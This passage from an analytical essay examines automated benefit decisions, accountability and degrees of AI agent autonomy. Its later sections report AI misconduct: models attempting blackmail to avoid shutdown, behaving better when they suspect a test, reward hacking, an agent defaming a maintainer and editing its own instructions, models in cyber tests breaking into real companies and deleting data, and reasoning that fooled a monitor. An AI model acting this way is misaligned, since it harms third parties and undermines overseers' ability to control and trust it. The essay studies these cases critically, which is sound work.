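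Lazar also suggests a rough test, on which power over a person belongs to whoever can substantially affect them, could have acted otherwise, and isn't under someone else's effective control. A system that only applies programmed rules may be just a tool of the people who installed it, but one that has learned its own rules and works too fast and too widely for them to control may hold power itself. The managers at Odell's agency can change the threshold or switch off the software any evening, so he is under their power.

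The trouble with the argument is that the caseworker looks more like Pettit's master than the software does. She can be lenient one day and harsh the next, while a fixed rule gives the same result for the same facts. Odell can also point to the rule if the agency departs from it.

Odell could reply that the managers can still do as they like, and that without the caseworker one fewer person can object. The managers are also harder for him to find. *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* describes the people who run such systems, in contrast to old-fashioned bureaucrats, as hidden behind an "algorithmic curtain". This is a good reply, but the problem it identifies is the managers' power, and Marsh is subject to that power too. Her caseworker can't protect her from a bad rule that the agency makes staff follow, as Dutch parents discovered. A published rule, an outside auditor and a tribunal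 able to strike the rule down would do more for both applicants than the caseworker does for Marsh.

Huq, a legal scholar, doubts that individual rights can do much about concentrated power. People who face a powerful agency one by one cannot easily use those rights together, so Huq would rather break up that power directly.

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, is more concerned with whether people can understand the power over them. He argues that legitimate public decisions must allow people to take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by limiting both. He gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item on whichever shelf has room. The workers know that the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything without the algorithm's directions. Danaher thinks that when the state uses coercion, people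 must be able to examine the factors behind the result as well as know the general purpose.

Danaher argues that trade secrets, machine learning and layers of interacting software make an obvious remedy, building systems that people can understand, very difficult. Adding a human reviewer may not help, because the reviewer may not understand the output. Even if experts can understand it, ordinary citizens will have to take their word for it. The systems may catch more tax evaders and could be less biased than officials, so Danaher doesn't conclude that governments should give them up.

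Opacity is a serious fault, but an advisory score can be just as opaque, and Danaher's definition of algocracy includes systems that people supervise. Odell received the same true reasons as Marsh, so the argument from opacity gives him no complaint that Marsh lacks.

### Who answers for the refusal

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that it is unfair to blame the makers of learning machines for behaviour they could neither predict nor control. Robert Sparrow similarly argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that if an autonomous weapon commits a war crime, it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commanding officer and pointless to blame the machine. Sparrow concluded that it is wrong to fight with such weapons when nobody can be held responsible for the killings.

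For a benefit claim, the argument has four premises:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a decision only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody at the agency controls or foresees what a trained model will do with one particular file.
3. The model itself can't bear blame.
4. People are entitled to have somebody answer for a serious decision about them.

The decision to refuse Odell was correct, so there is nothing to blame anyone for. His complaint would be that he carried a risk he hadn't agreed to, like a passenger who learns after a safe journey that the driver had no insurance.

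Those who hold the deploying body responsible argue that it didn't need to foresee the particular decision. A water company that stops testing its supply can't know which household will fall ill, but people still rightly blame it. The agency chose the model and the threshold, and it chose not to review the decisions. If its own tests showed that 5% of refusals would be wrong, it knew that some applicants would suffer, though not which ones.

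Odell might answer that blaming "the agency" leaves no person to face him. The developers can blame the managers, the managers can blame the developers, and both can blame a minister who has since left office. This is a common and old problem in large organisations, and Marsh would face it too if her caseworker had followed a bad manual. The agency can deal with it by naming an official who must answer for the threshold and its results. The problem would be harder to solve if the software kept changing its own rules after launch, but the benefit model changes only when someone has it retrained.

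### The reviewer who takes the blame

An agency can also hold the wrong person responsible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the system at the operator's expense.

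Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. The control room had no direct reading of the cooling water in a crucial tank, so they had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full throughout. The managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline attributing the accident mainly to human error.

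Something similar happened after Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot suddenly handed control to two junior pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, though Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the sensors. Elish accepts that both crews made mistakes and that automation has made flying much safer overall.

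Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the fault, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the story became widely known. Elish expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents in which the operator seemed able to act.

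AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for AI to draft rulings on unemployment claims from hearing transcripts and evidence. A human referee reviews each draft and signs it if she agrees. If she disagrees, she has to revise it, and the department investigates the discrepancy. The plan aims to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes, which could raise a referee's output in a forty-hour week from 13 rulings to 480. If one draft in twenty were wrong, a hypothetical rate, she would have to catch 24 faulty drafts a week to avoid signing them.

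Narrowing someone's choices doesn't necessarily make them feel less responsible. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten emergencies, participants had seven seconds to choose an action. Depending on the group, an AI system left all six actions available or blocked the least safe ones, leaving four, two or one. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure.

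Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than the others. Those with two felt no less responsible than those with all six, although the AI had ruled out most of their options. Restricting people to one action left them nothing to decide, but it also made the drone safer, because this group's decisions were the most accurate. Having two or four options instead of six brought no detectable improvement. The people who felt less responsible didn't hold the developer more responsible, and the paper is inconsistent about whether they held the AI more responsible.

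These were laypeople in a simulation, and someone can feel responsible without being responsible. A manager could exploit that feeling by giving reviewers a second button that makes no practical difference. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". Their participants could always reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because it wouldn't have saved the drone.

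Nominal review is slightly more accurate than no review if the hurried reviewer catches a few wrong refusals and overturns no correct ones, but it can weaken accountability. If the software wrongly refuses 500 people with no reviewers involved, journalists will ask who chose the threshold. If caseworkers had signed all 500 refusals, the managers could say that trained staff had approved each one. The applicants might also think that someone had considered their claims properly, and be less likely to appeal.

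An agency could avoid the worst of this by keeping the hurried reviewers, because they catch some mistakes, and stating publicly that the managers are responsible for any the reviewers miss.

### A hearing from someone who can respond

Marsh's caseworker could have changed her mind, and Odell can build a better argument on this than on power or blame. Before the state makes a serious decision against someone, it should let that person give reasons against it. That opportunity means little unless the decision-maker can act on those reasons, including ones that the people who wrote the rules never thought of. Software that compares a score with 60 can't act on them. So the agency denied Odell a hearing, even though a hearing wouldn't have changed the result.

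*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq 2020) rejects this and every other general argument for such a right. Huq reasons that because people design and test all of these systems, the right can only mean human judgement after the software has classified the individual.

One of Huq's examples seems to support the right. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, couldn't get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, and one conscientious official found the mistake. But Huq considers the right's effects across all cases. Some people who ask for review will have a real error to correct and others won't, and officials can't reliably tell them apart. Wealthier and better-informed people are also more likely to ask. After the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, the differences between judges' sentences rose sharply and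 in some places almost doubled.

Those points concern accuracy, which is equal in Odell's case, but Huq also doubts that a human decision is more dignified. An official is a powerful stranger who examines a person's failings and may take a dislike to them. People on welfare, who often face stigma, might find software easier to deal with. A hope for mercy can't support a right to a human decision, because nobody is entitled to mercy. Governments already make many decisions without giving reasons, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case. Huq adds that software's decisions do have reasons behind them, which its designers settled in advance.

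That last point is the least convincing, because reasons settled in advance can explain a refusal but can't answer a new objection to it. Huq replies that a closed rule makes unexpected facts irrelevant, so a human reviewer would have nothing to do. This is true of the savings limit but much less true of a disability test, where evidence such as Pell's letter may matter even though no one planned for it. Huq would improve the model's data instead of adding a reviewer, which is good advice for the agency but too late to help an applicant it has already refused.

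Huq accepts some limits on what machines should decide. Huq thinks they can't make ethical judgements. Another limit concerns evidence about what someone did. Suppose a laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Someone who saw it at noon and someone who knows only the odds may both believe it was blue then, but only the first person's belief depends on what the screen was showing. Huq allows that blame may need evidence like the first person's.

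This suggests how an accurate decision could wrong someone. Michigan's software inferred fraud from mismatched records and unanswered questionnaires, so even a claimant who had lied could object that the accusation rested on little more than probability. But she could make the same objection to an official who relied on the same mismatch. Huq also points out that governments currently use machine learning mostly to make predictions, for which statistical evidence is less of a problem.

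Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. Such a decision would avoid flawed training data and meet the usual industry standards. This right would have helped Taylor and many people in Michigan, but it would not help Odell, because his refusal was already accurate.

The claim that software can't respond to reasons is also weaker than it was in 2020. A current language model can read an unexpected objection, answer it and change its conclusion. If the agency had let Odell argue with one before refusing him, his only complaint could be that he hadn't argued with a person. Solove and Matsumi would take that complaint seriously, because they think decisions about people's lives call for emotion and moral judgement. But Marsh's caseworker refused her from a file without meeting her, so it is unclear how much of either she received.

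Odell's complaint is therefore strongest where the test leaves room for judgement and the software could not have considered anything he said. In those cases his complaint is valid and doesn't stem from the model's errors, so it somewhat supports the view that autonomy is a distinct danger. The agency could address most of it by sending Odell a draft refusal and letting him reply to someone or something able to change the decision.

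### What people prefer

Many people would side with Odell. For *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 777 people in the United States. Each rated how acceptable human and automated decision-making would be in one of four settings.

| Setting | Found human decisions acceptable | Found automated decisions acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Job applications | 75.8% | 44.3% |
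| Mortgages | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Prison sentences | 45.7% | 32.9% |
| Health insurance | 49% | 48% |

The preference for human decisions was statistically significant in every setting except insurance. Participants said a person could make allowances for a young borrower or an immigrant with a short credit history, or notice that a prisoner had changed. They also worried that an employee's prejudice, mood or sales targets could affect the outcome, and some thought software would treat everyone equally. In the prison setting, members of minority groups found automation less acceptable than other participants did.

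These ratings don't quite measure attitudes to autonomy. In each scenario, one company made the decision and another had built a system to assess a relevant risk, such as the chance of default. Participants may have been thinking about who should assess the risk rather than whether a person should consider the case before a decision takes effect. The scenarios were also hypothetical.

Even a clear result wouldn't settle the moral question. Many of the participants' reasons were about accuracy, and someone who prefers a human lender because she expects better judgement might change her mind if the software turned out to be more accurate. Odell's complaint has to hold even in that case. Acting on a preference can also do harm. Huq describes how Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure in 2018 and stopped using a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes. Relying on human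 judgement instead, the city found them at a far lower rate.

The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), which supports Huq, suggests that people may come to demand that AI make government decisions. If a decision wronged someone only by going against public opinion, the refusal could wrong Odell today, while an identical one might not wrong his daughter in thirty years. And a majority who are happy with software can't give up a hearing on behalf of someone who wants one.

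Agencies still have practical reasons to consider such surveys. If people distrust automated refusals, some who are entitled to a benefit may never apply for it, and a comparison based on the claims an agency receives would not include them.

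## Systems that choose their own means

The software that refused Odell could only grant his claim or refuse it. Someone had specified both options in advance, and an auditor could count how often each was wrong. An agent, which receives a goal and chooses the steps itself, may take actions that nobody specified.

### Two senses of "more autonomous"

People use "more autonomous" to describe two changes. One removes people from the steps between a system's output and its effect, as when the agency stops asking caseworkers to sign refusals. The other gives the system more freedom in how it pursues a goal. The agency can make either change without the other.

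| | A caseworker approves each step | Steps take effect without a caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed procedure | The software recommends a refusal and the caseworker signs it | The software sends the refusal overnight |
| Free choice of means | An agent drafts letters and proposes enquiries, and the caseworker sends them | An agent sends letters, makes enquiries and stops payments |

Autonomy in the strict sense increases from left to right, and freedom of means increases from top to bottom.

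Chan and colleagues describe four characteristics of agents, two of which separate autonomy from the freedom to choose means. *Directness of impact* is close to autonomy in the strict sense, while *underspecification*, the lack of concrete instructions on how to reach a goal, leaves the system to choose how. The other two are *goal-directedness* and *long-term planning*.

Their example is a literature review. A researcher using a search engine types the queries, chooses the papers, follows up their references and writes the text. With a more agentic system, the researcher supplies only the topic and no longer decides which papers matter.

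Chan and colleagues link autonomy mainly to directness of impact. They take from robotics a definition of autonomy as the ability to run for a long time without an operator, which leaves largely open what the machine may do in that time. They see some overlap between autonomy and the other three characteristics, but prefer separate terms because "autonomy" combines things that can vary independently. For example, Pell's automated refusal has a very direct impact, but the software follows a fixed rule and does no planning.

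### An agent told to reduce overpayments

Suppose the agency gives an agent the goal of reducing overpayments to people who already receive the benefit. The agent can read files, contact employers, write letters and set deadlines. It can also stop a payment if the claimant doesn't reply in time.

This freedom could help someone like Pell. The agent could open the consultant's letter, ask Pell about the gaps in her work history and learn that she was in hospital. Chan and colleagues point out that a system with more freedom searches a larger set of solutions, so it may find a better one than people would. They cite AlphaGo, a program that beat a world champion at the board game Go in a match where it played a move that seemed confusing.

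The larger set of solutions also includes harmful ones. Suppose the agent reviews 1,000 claimants, 50 of whom no longer qualify, and compares two letters asking for new evidence. The 50 can't supply any, so their payments stop whichever letter the agent sends.

| | Clear letter, 28 days to reply | Dense letter, ten days to reply over Christmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible people whose payments stop | 50 | 50 |
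| Eligible people who miss the deadline | 19 of 950 | 190 of 950 |
| Total payments stopped, per month | £41,400 | £144,000 |
| Genuine overpayments stopped, per month | £30,000 | £30,000 |

If the agency measures success by the payments stopped, the agent will choose the second letter, and 171 more eligible people will lose their income. The agent's forecast of who would miss the deadline may have been accurate, and a better forecast would only help it find more harmful letters.

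The agent could do harm in other ways too. It could phone Pell's former employer to check her employment dates, and so reveal that she has claimed a disability benefit. It could send its enquiries first to people whose records suggest they rarely appeal.

The designers of the refusal software had to consider two outputs per claim. If the agent has 20 possible actions and takes six steps on a file, it can follow 20⁶, or 64 million, different sequences, not counting differences in the wording and timing of its letters. Most of these sequences will be harmless or nearly identical, but nobody can check them all.

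The agency can forbid a harmful method once it discovers the problem. But if it bans deadlines over Christmas, the agent may find that deadlines during the August holidays work almost as well. The agency could instead count only stopped payments that nobody disputes within a month, but that would reward the agent for choosing people who don't appeal.

Bringing back the caseworker may also help less here than it does with refusals, because each letter may look reasonable if she approves them one at a time. To see what was wrong, she would have to compare the response rates or review the whole plan before the agent started.

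### Why this may not be a bug

Chan and colleagues distinguish the harms of agency from bugs, and one of their examples helps explain why. Developers trained a system to get a high score in the boat-racing video game *CoastRunners*. The system left the course and drove in circles, earning a high score without finishing the race.

A system is *reward hacking* when it exploits a measure of success in a way its designers didn't foresee and may not want. Chan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Pan and others in which larger models or longer training could abruptly increase reward hacking. Improving a model usually reduces its errors, but it can make this problem worse.

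Rewarding the wrong thing could also be called a bug, located in the instructions instead of the code. Whether it counts as one is partly a question of definition, but the distinction matters for testing. A tester finds an ordinary bug by comparing the output with the right answer. In the overpayment example, a tester who checked individual decisions would find nothing wrong, because every claimant who lost a payment had missed a deadline and the rules allowed the agency to stop the money.

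Chan and colleagues wrote in 2023 that systems able to act over long periods in open-ended settings were not yet in wide public use. Since then, researchers have tested much more capable agents, and some agents have harmed real people and companies.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere tested 16 language models from several developers. They let each model read and send email at an invented company. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon.

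Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%, although nobody had told the models to threaten him. When the researchers explicitly told the models not to use personal affairs as leverage, they attempted blackmail less often but didn't stop altogether.

The experiment shows that a model can choose a harmful method that nobody suggested, and that forbidding the method may not prevent it. The percentages don't measure how often an agent would blackmail someone in ordinary use, because the company, the executive and the affair were fictional and the researchers designed the scenario to give the models few other ways to protect their goals.

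Claude Opus 4 also behaved differently depending on whether it treated the scenario as real. When the researchers asked it to consider whether the scenario was real or a test, it attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the scenario was real and 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that the scenario was a test. Agents that recognise a test may therefore behave better in it than they would elsewhere.

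### A published attack on a volunteer

Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes how an agent called MJ Rathbun attacked his reputation in February 2026 after he closed its request to add code to matplotlib. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, free charting software that people download about 130 million times a month. The project required a person who understood the changes to be involved in any new code.

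The agent then researched his contributions and personal information, and published a post of about 1,100 words about him on its own blog. The post accused him of prejudice, claimed he felt threatened by AI, and presented invented details as facts. The agent later published an apology. The original request, the attack and the apology came within 59 hours of continuous activity.

The agent's anonymous operator came forward in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work. When the agent reported other people's comments, the operator usually replied with messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication,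 but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

A file of instructions described the agent's personality. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", but it contained no instruction to make personal attacks. The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when those two lines had appeared.

No outsider has the full activity logs, so the operator's account could be false. In a follow-up post, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. He is well informed, but he was also the target. The speed of the work supports the first explanation, as does the difference between the agent's writing and the operator's.

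If that explanation is right, it is very unlikely that anyone would have checked for this harm. Someone checking a coding agent beforehand would look for faulty code, stolen passwords and deleted files. The agent had a blog only so that the operator could follow its progress, but it used the blog to pressure the person who had turned it down.

Shambaugh recalls that Anthropic had called its blackmail scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely, and argues that the threat is no longer theoretical. His case differs from those scenarios because the agent published its accusations without first demanding anything. He suffered less than many people would have because he could publish a reply and other developers could read the original exchange.

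### Tests that reached real companies

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported in July that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests. The company found a fourth case in August and in September published an assessment of why the models had behaved this way.

In each test, a model was asked to break into an invented target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The models worked for 10 to 34 hours without anyone approving their actions.

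| Model | What it did to real systems | What Anthropic found afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Put a malicious package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. It then used login details from one of the 15 systems that installed the package to enter a security company's database. | In reruns with clearer signs that the internet was real, it still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. |
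| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name similar to the invented target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. | In reruns with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead significantly less often. |
| An internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties. | It stopped after recognising that the systems were real, but in most reruns it continued. |
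| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task. | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in the same depth. |

Mythos 5's route to PyPI shows how a simple goal can produce unexpected steps. It needed an account to publish the package, an email address to open the account, and a phone number to register the email address. It tried to use other people's login details for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. A designer listing the dangers of a test that begins "find the hidden text" would probably not have predicted most of these steps.

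In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same computer outputs one at a time, without the rest of the task, the copies were much more likely to identify the outputs as real. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The company found no attempt by the model to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task.

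The reasoning also misled an automated monitor that Anthropic tested later. The monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted that the environment was simulated. A human reviewer who relied on the agent's explanation might make the same mistake. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

The four incidents happened on real systems, but Anthropic's follow-up tests were simulated. In one replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after writing that they were in a simulation. They were right, so the 30% may overstate how often they would harm a real company, although Mythos 5 had also written that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real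 companies.

Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe as these. Most of those transcripts probably gave a model no chance to reach an outside system, so the search doesn't establish a risk of four in 481 million. In the four incidents, the models were also running without their usual safeguards and under instructions to carry out an attack. A benefits agent would have no such instructions, but its goal could still give it reasons to take steps its designers didn't expect.

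### Tests of agents that decide about people

*AgentFairBench* (2026) comes closer to Pell's situation. It tests whether agents discriminate when they decide about job applicants, borrowers and patients. In the hiring test, the agent reads a candidate's profile, decides whether to advance the person and gives a quality score from 0 to 100. In lending, it approves or refuses a loan and chooses one of five interest-rate bands. In medicine, it decides whether to escalate a case and rates its urgency from 1 to 5.

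Recording a score as well as a decision can reveal unfairness that the decision alone would hide. A lending agent might approve equal shares of two groups but put qualified people from one group in a higher interest-rate band. Someone who counted only approvals would miss the extra interest those borrowers paid.

But the test fixes the agent's possible answers in advance, so it examines discrimination by a system much like the old refusal software, except that a language model makes the choice. An overpayment agent could score perfectly on such a test and still send its letters at Christmas. To find that problem, a tester would have to run the agent for weeks in a realistic simulated agency and examine how it reached its results.

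### The case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that risks increase as people give up more control to an agent. It classifies systems into five levels by which parts of a program the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between two paths, then chooses which tools to use and how, and then decides whether to continue. A fully autonomous agent writes and runs its own code beyond any limits people have set.

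That definition mostly concerns how freely a system can choose its means. The software that refused Odell overnight would be at the second-lowest level, because it only chooses between granting and refusing. A ban on agents that are fully autonomous in this sense would therefore exempt nearly all the benefit systems that have harmed people, including Michigan's fraud software and Robodebt.

Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research, product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports, and considered how autonomy affects 14 values. They judge that more autonomy increases the risks to nine of them, including safety, privacy and accuracy. For the other five, such as efficiency and equity, they see both benefits and risks. On safety, they mainly argue that actions that seem harmless individually can combine to do harm, and that a system able to write new code may create processes outside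 the limits people set for it. They find no clear benefit from full autonomy that would justify these risks, and favour semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control.

The review gives reasons to expect risk to rise, but doesn't measure whether it does. In one of its historical examples, from 1980, American warning computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. This is a strong argument for having a person check before anyone takes an irreversible step. But the computers had no freedom to choose their means, so the example provides little evidence about the special danger of agents.

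The cybersecurity incidents fit the argument better. The models chose their own methods, and several harmless-looking steps, such as registering an email address, led to an attack on real companies.

### The case for degrees of autonomy

Feng and colleagues would let developers choose how much autonomy an agent should have for a particular task. Applied to the overpayment agent, their five levels might look like this:

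| Level | The caseworker's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | She runs the review and asks the agent for help, such as finding an employer's number |
| 2 | Collaborator | They plan and divide the work, and she can take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent runs the review and asks for her advice, but she can't take over its work |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts her only when it is stuck or before consequential actions |
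| 5 | Observer | She can read the agent's log and switch it off |

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent at the fourth level may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential. Any agency would require approval before the agent stops a payment, but it might not before the agent sets the date on a letter. They also warn that approvers may lose interest and approve whatever they are shown, which an agent with the wrong objective could exploit.

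They don't rule out the fifth level, because people may make the result worse when the information is too complex for them to follow, and because an agent in a closed environment can't affect the outside world. The first reason is consistent with the bail judges whose overrides mostly made decisions less accurate. The second is harder to rely on after the four Anthropic incidents, which all happened in environments that were supposed to be closed.

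Feng and colleagues propose certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. An outside body would issue each certificate for a particular model, set of tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed. For example, Pell's agency would need a new certificate before letting its agent phone employers. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) already uses the five levels to help classify the risk of agents that organisations build in-house, with stricter controls at higher levels.

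To find an agent's level, the certifying body would first have it attempt a set of tasks alone. If it failed, the testers would gradually add human help until it reached a chosen success rate. The test would measure how much help the agent needs to succeed, but not whether its methods are acceptable. An overpayment agent could therefore qualify for the fifth level by sending misleading letters that were effective.

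Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate systems on four separate scales: autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can change its environment, and how much that environment matters), goal complexity, and generality (the range of tasks it can do). AlphaGo has intermediate autonomy but low efficacy, because it can affect only a game. A Waymo self-driving car rates high on both.

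Separate ratings explain why the refusal software and the overpayment agent need different oversight, even if both act without a caseworker. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that people can check a system with a simple goal by comparing its outputs with its instructions. This becomes harder when an agent has to balance several aims, such as reducing overpayments and avoiding hardship, over a long period.

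Their scale for efficacy doesn't fit public benefits well. It distinguishes simulated environments, physical ones, and "mediated" ones, in which a person has to act on the system's output. Software that stops a benefit payment fits none of these categories, because it takes away someone's income without touching a physical object or waiting for a person to act. An assessor who applied the scale mechanically might rate the software's efficacy too low.

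Kasirzadeh and Gabriel disagree with Mitchell and colleagues less than the papers' titles suggest. They also consider full autonomy undesirable unless a system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited and it is reliably aligned with people's aims. Even a one-line savings rule would fail the first condition if it stopped real payments without oversight. On this point their approach is stricter than the proposed ban, which covers only systems that write and run their own code.

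### Do the deploying body's choices explain the harm?

A sceptic can accept all these cases and still deny that the agents' freedom was the cause. MJ Rathbun's operator gave it a public blog, told it to reply without asking and didn't read what it published. Anthropic used a seriously misconfigured test environment, switched off the models' safeguards and didn't specify which systems were off limits. The benefits agency chose to reward its agent for stopping payments. On this view, people should discuss those decisions instead of the machine's supposed character.

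Anthropic's findings partly support this. The company believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Shambaugh also thinks the degree of autonomy makes little practical difference to the public, because an agent that makes a personal attack without being told to shows how easily someone could order such an attack.

The sceptic is right about responsibility, because an organisation that deploys a system can be responsible for a risk without having foreseen the particular harm. But other evidence suggests that the organisation's choices only partly explain the harm.

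Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and it still took unauthorised actions on the live internet. OpenAI reported in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. This kind of harm can therefore happen without a configuration mistake, and attempting to isolate a model doesn't always prevent it.

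The replication test supports the same conclusion. Anthropic put different models in the same situation, and the rate of severely harmful actions ranged from about 30% to about 80%. The deploying body's choices were the same for every model, so they can't explain the difference. The sceptic could reply that the models themselves explain it and that the remedy is to train better ones, as proponents of the distraction view recommend. Better training does seem to help, but it hasn't yet solved the problem, since the rate in the newer models is still about 30%.

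Letting a system choose its own means can also change how the people in charge behave. *Need or Reputation?* (2026), which concerns language models that screen people, notes that delegating to machines can reduce people's sense of responsibility and make dishonesty more common. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025). Participants earned more money by reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about three-quarters when they gave a machine explicit rules. Fewer than one in five were honest when they only had to set the machine a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit.

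A vague goal let those participants profit from cheating without having to ask for it. Similarly, an official who would never write "send confusing letters to disabled people at Christmas" might readily write "reduce overpayments". The official is still to blame for not asking how the agent reduces them. But with the old software, someone would have had to choose the deadline and put their name to it.

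Agents also make it harder to tell which harms come from autonomy. The definition of a distinct danger assumes a fixed rule, but an agent makes up part of the rule as it works, for instance when it sets a deadline. If a caseworker would have approved the Christmas letters, removing her from the process added no harm, and the damage came from the agent's freedom to choose its means and the agency's measure of success. If she would have stopped the letters, 171 eligible people lost their payments because she was removed.

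## The evidence that would measure autonomy's contribution

The agency could have tested whether a caseworker would stop the Christmas letters by showing them to some caseworkers before sending them out. Agencies seldom run such tests. Most of what people know about automated decisions comes from scandals, official performance figures and appeals, all of which mix the effect of autonomy with other factors.

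### Scandals and success stories

Suppose 200 agencies let software decide alone, another 200 use caseworkers, and ten agencies in each group have an equally serious fault. Journalists expose eight of the ten software faults because the software treated thousands of people in the same odd way. They expose only two of the ten caseworker faults because the same harm looks like a string of individual mistakes. Counting scandals would then make automation look four times as dangerous. It could also understate automation's danger if people refused by software never learn that anything went wrong.

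Automation also tends to come with other changes, as Robodebt came with income averaging and a larger caseload. If an agency automates because it has lost a third of its staff, the fair comparison is with the overworked caseworkers it would otherwise have, not the larger team it had the year before.

Success stories can also leave an algorithm's contribution unclear. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to flag possible fraud in requests for advances, which people can receive while waiting for their first Universal Credit payment. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), states that the model contributed to more than halving the estimated scale of this fraud. But Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the department's top official told MPs the model had directly saved less than £5 million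 in three years. Staff had refused about 7,000 requests that the model flagged, while other improvements had prevented considerably more fraud. Both statements can be true, because "contributed to" doesn't specify how much of the reduction came from the model.

Academic studies that compare courts before and after they adopt a new tool are often weak too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 22 observational studies of risk assessment that found small falls in imprisonment and reoffending, but also a serious risk of bias in more than half of the studies.

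### Outcomes that nobody sees

A bank never learns whether a refused borrower would have repaid. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem because the decision determines whose outcome is recorded. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail, following Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017). When a court detains a defendant, nobody can observe whether he would have committed another crime if released.

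Suppose a bank accepts 600 of 1,000 applicants and 60 of them default. It knows that 10% of the people it accepted were bad risks, but the number of good risks among the 400 it refused could be anything from 0 to 400. The bank could estimate that number by assuming that refused applicants would have behaved like accepted ones with the same income and credit history, but this assumption fails if a loan officer refused some of them for a reason the record doesn't contain, such as an evasive answer.

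*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses this situation. If the decision-maker may have seen information that isn't in the record, the paper can only narrow the answer to a range, and only for certain measures of error. To get a single figure, it must assume that chance alone determined which people with the same record were accepted, and that everyone had some chance of being accepted and some chance of being rejected.

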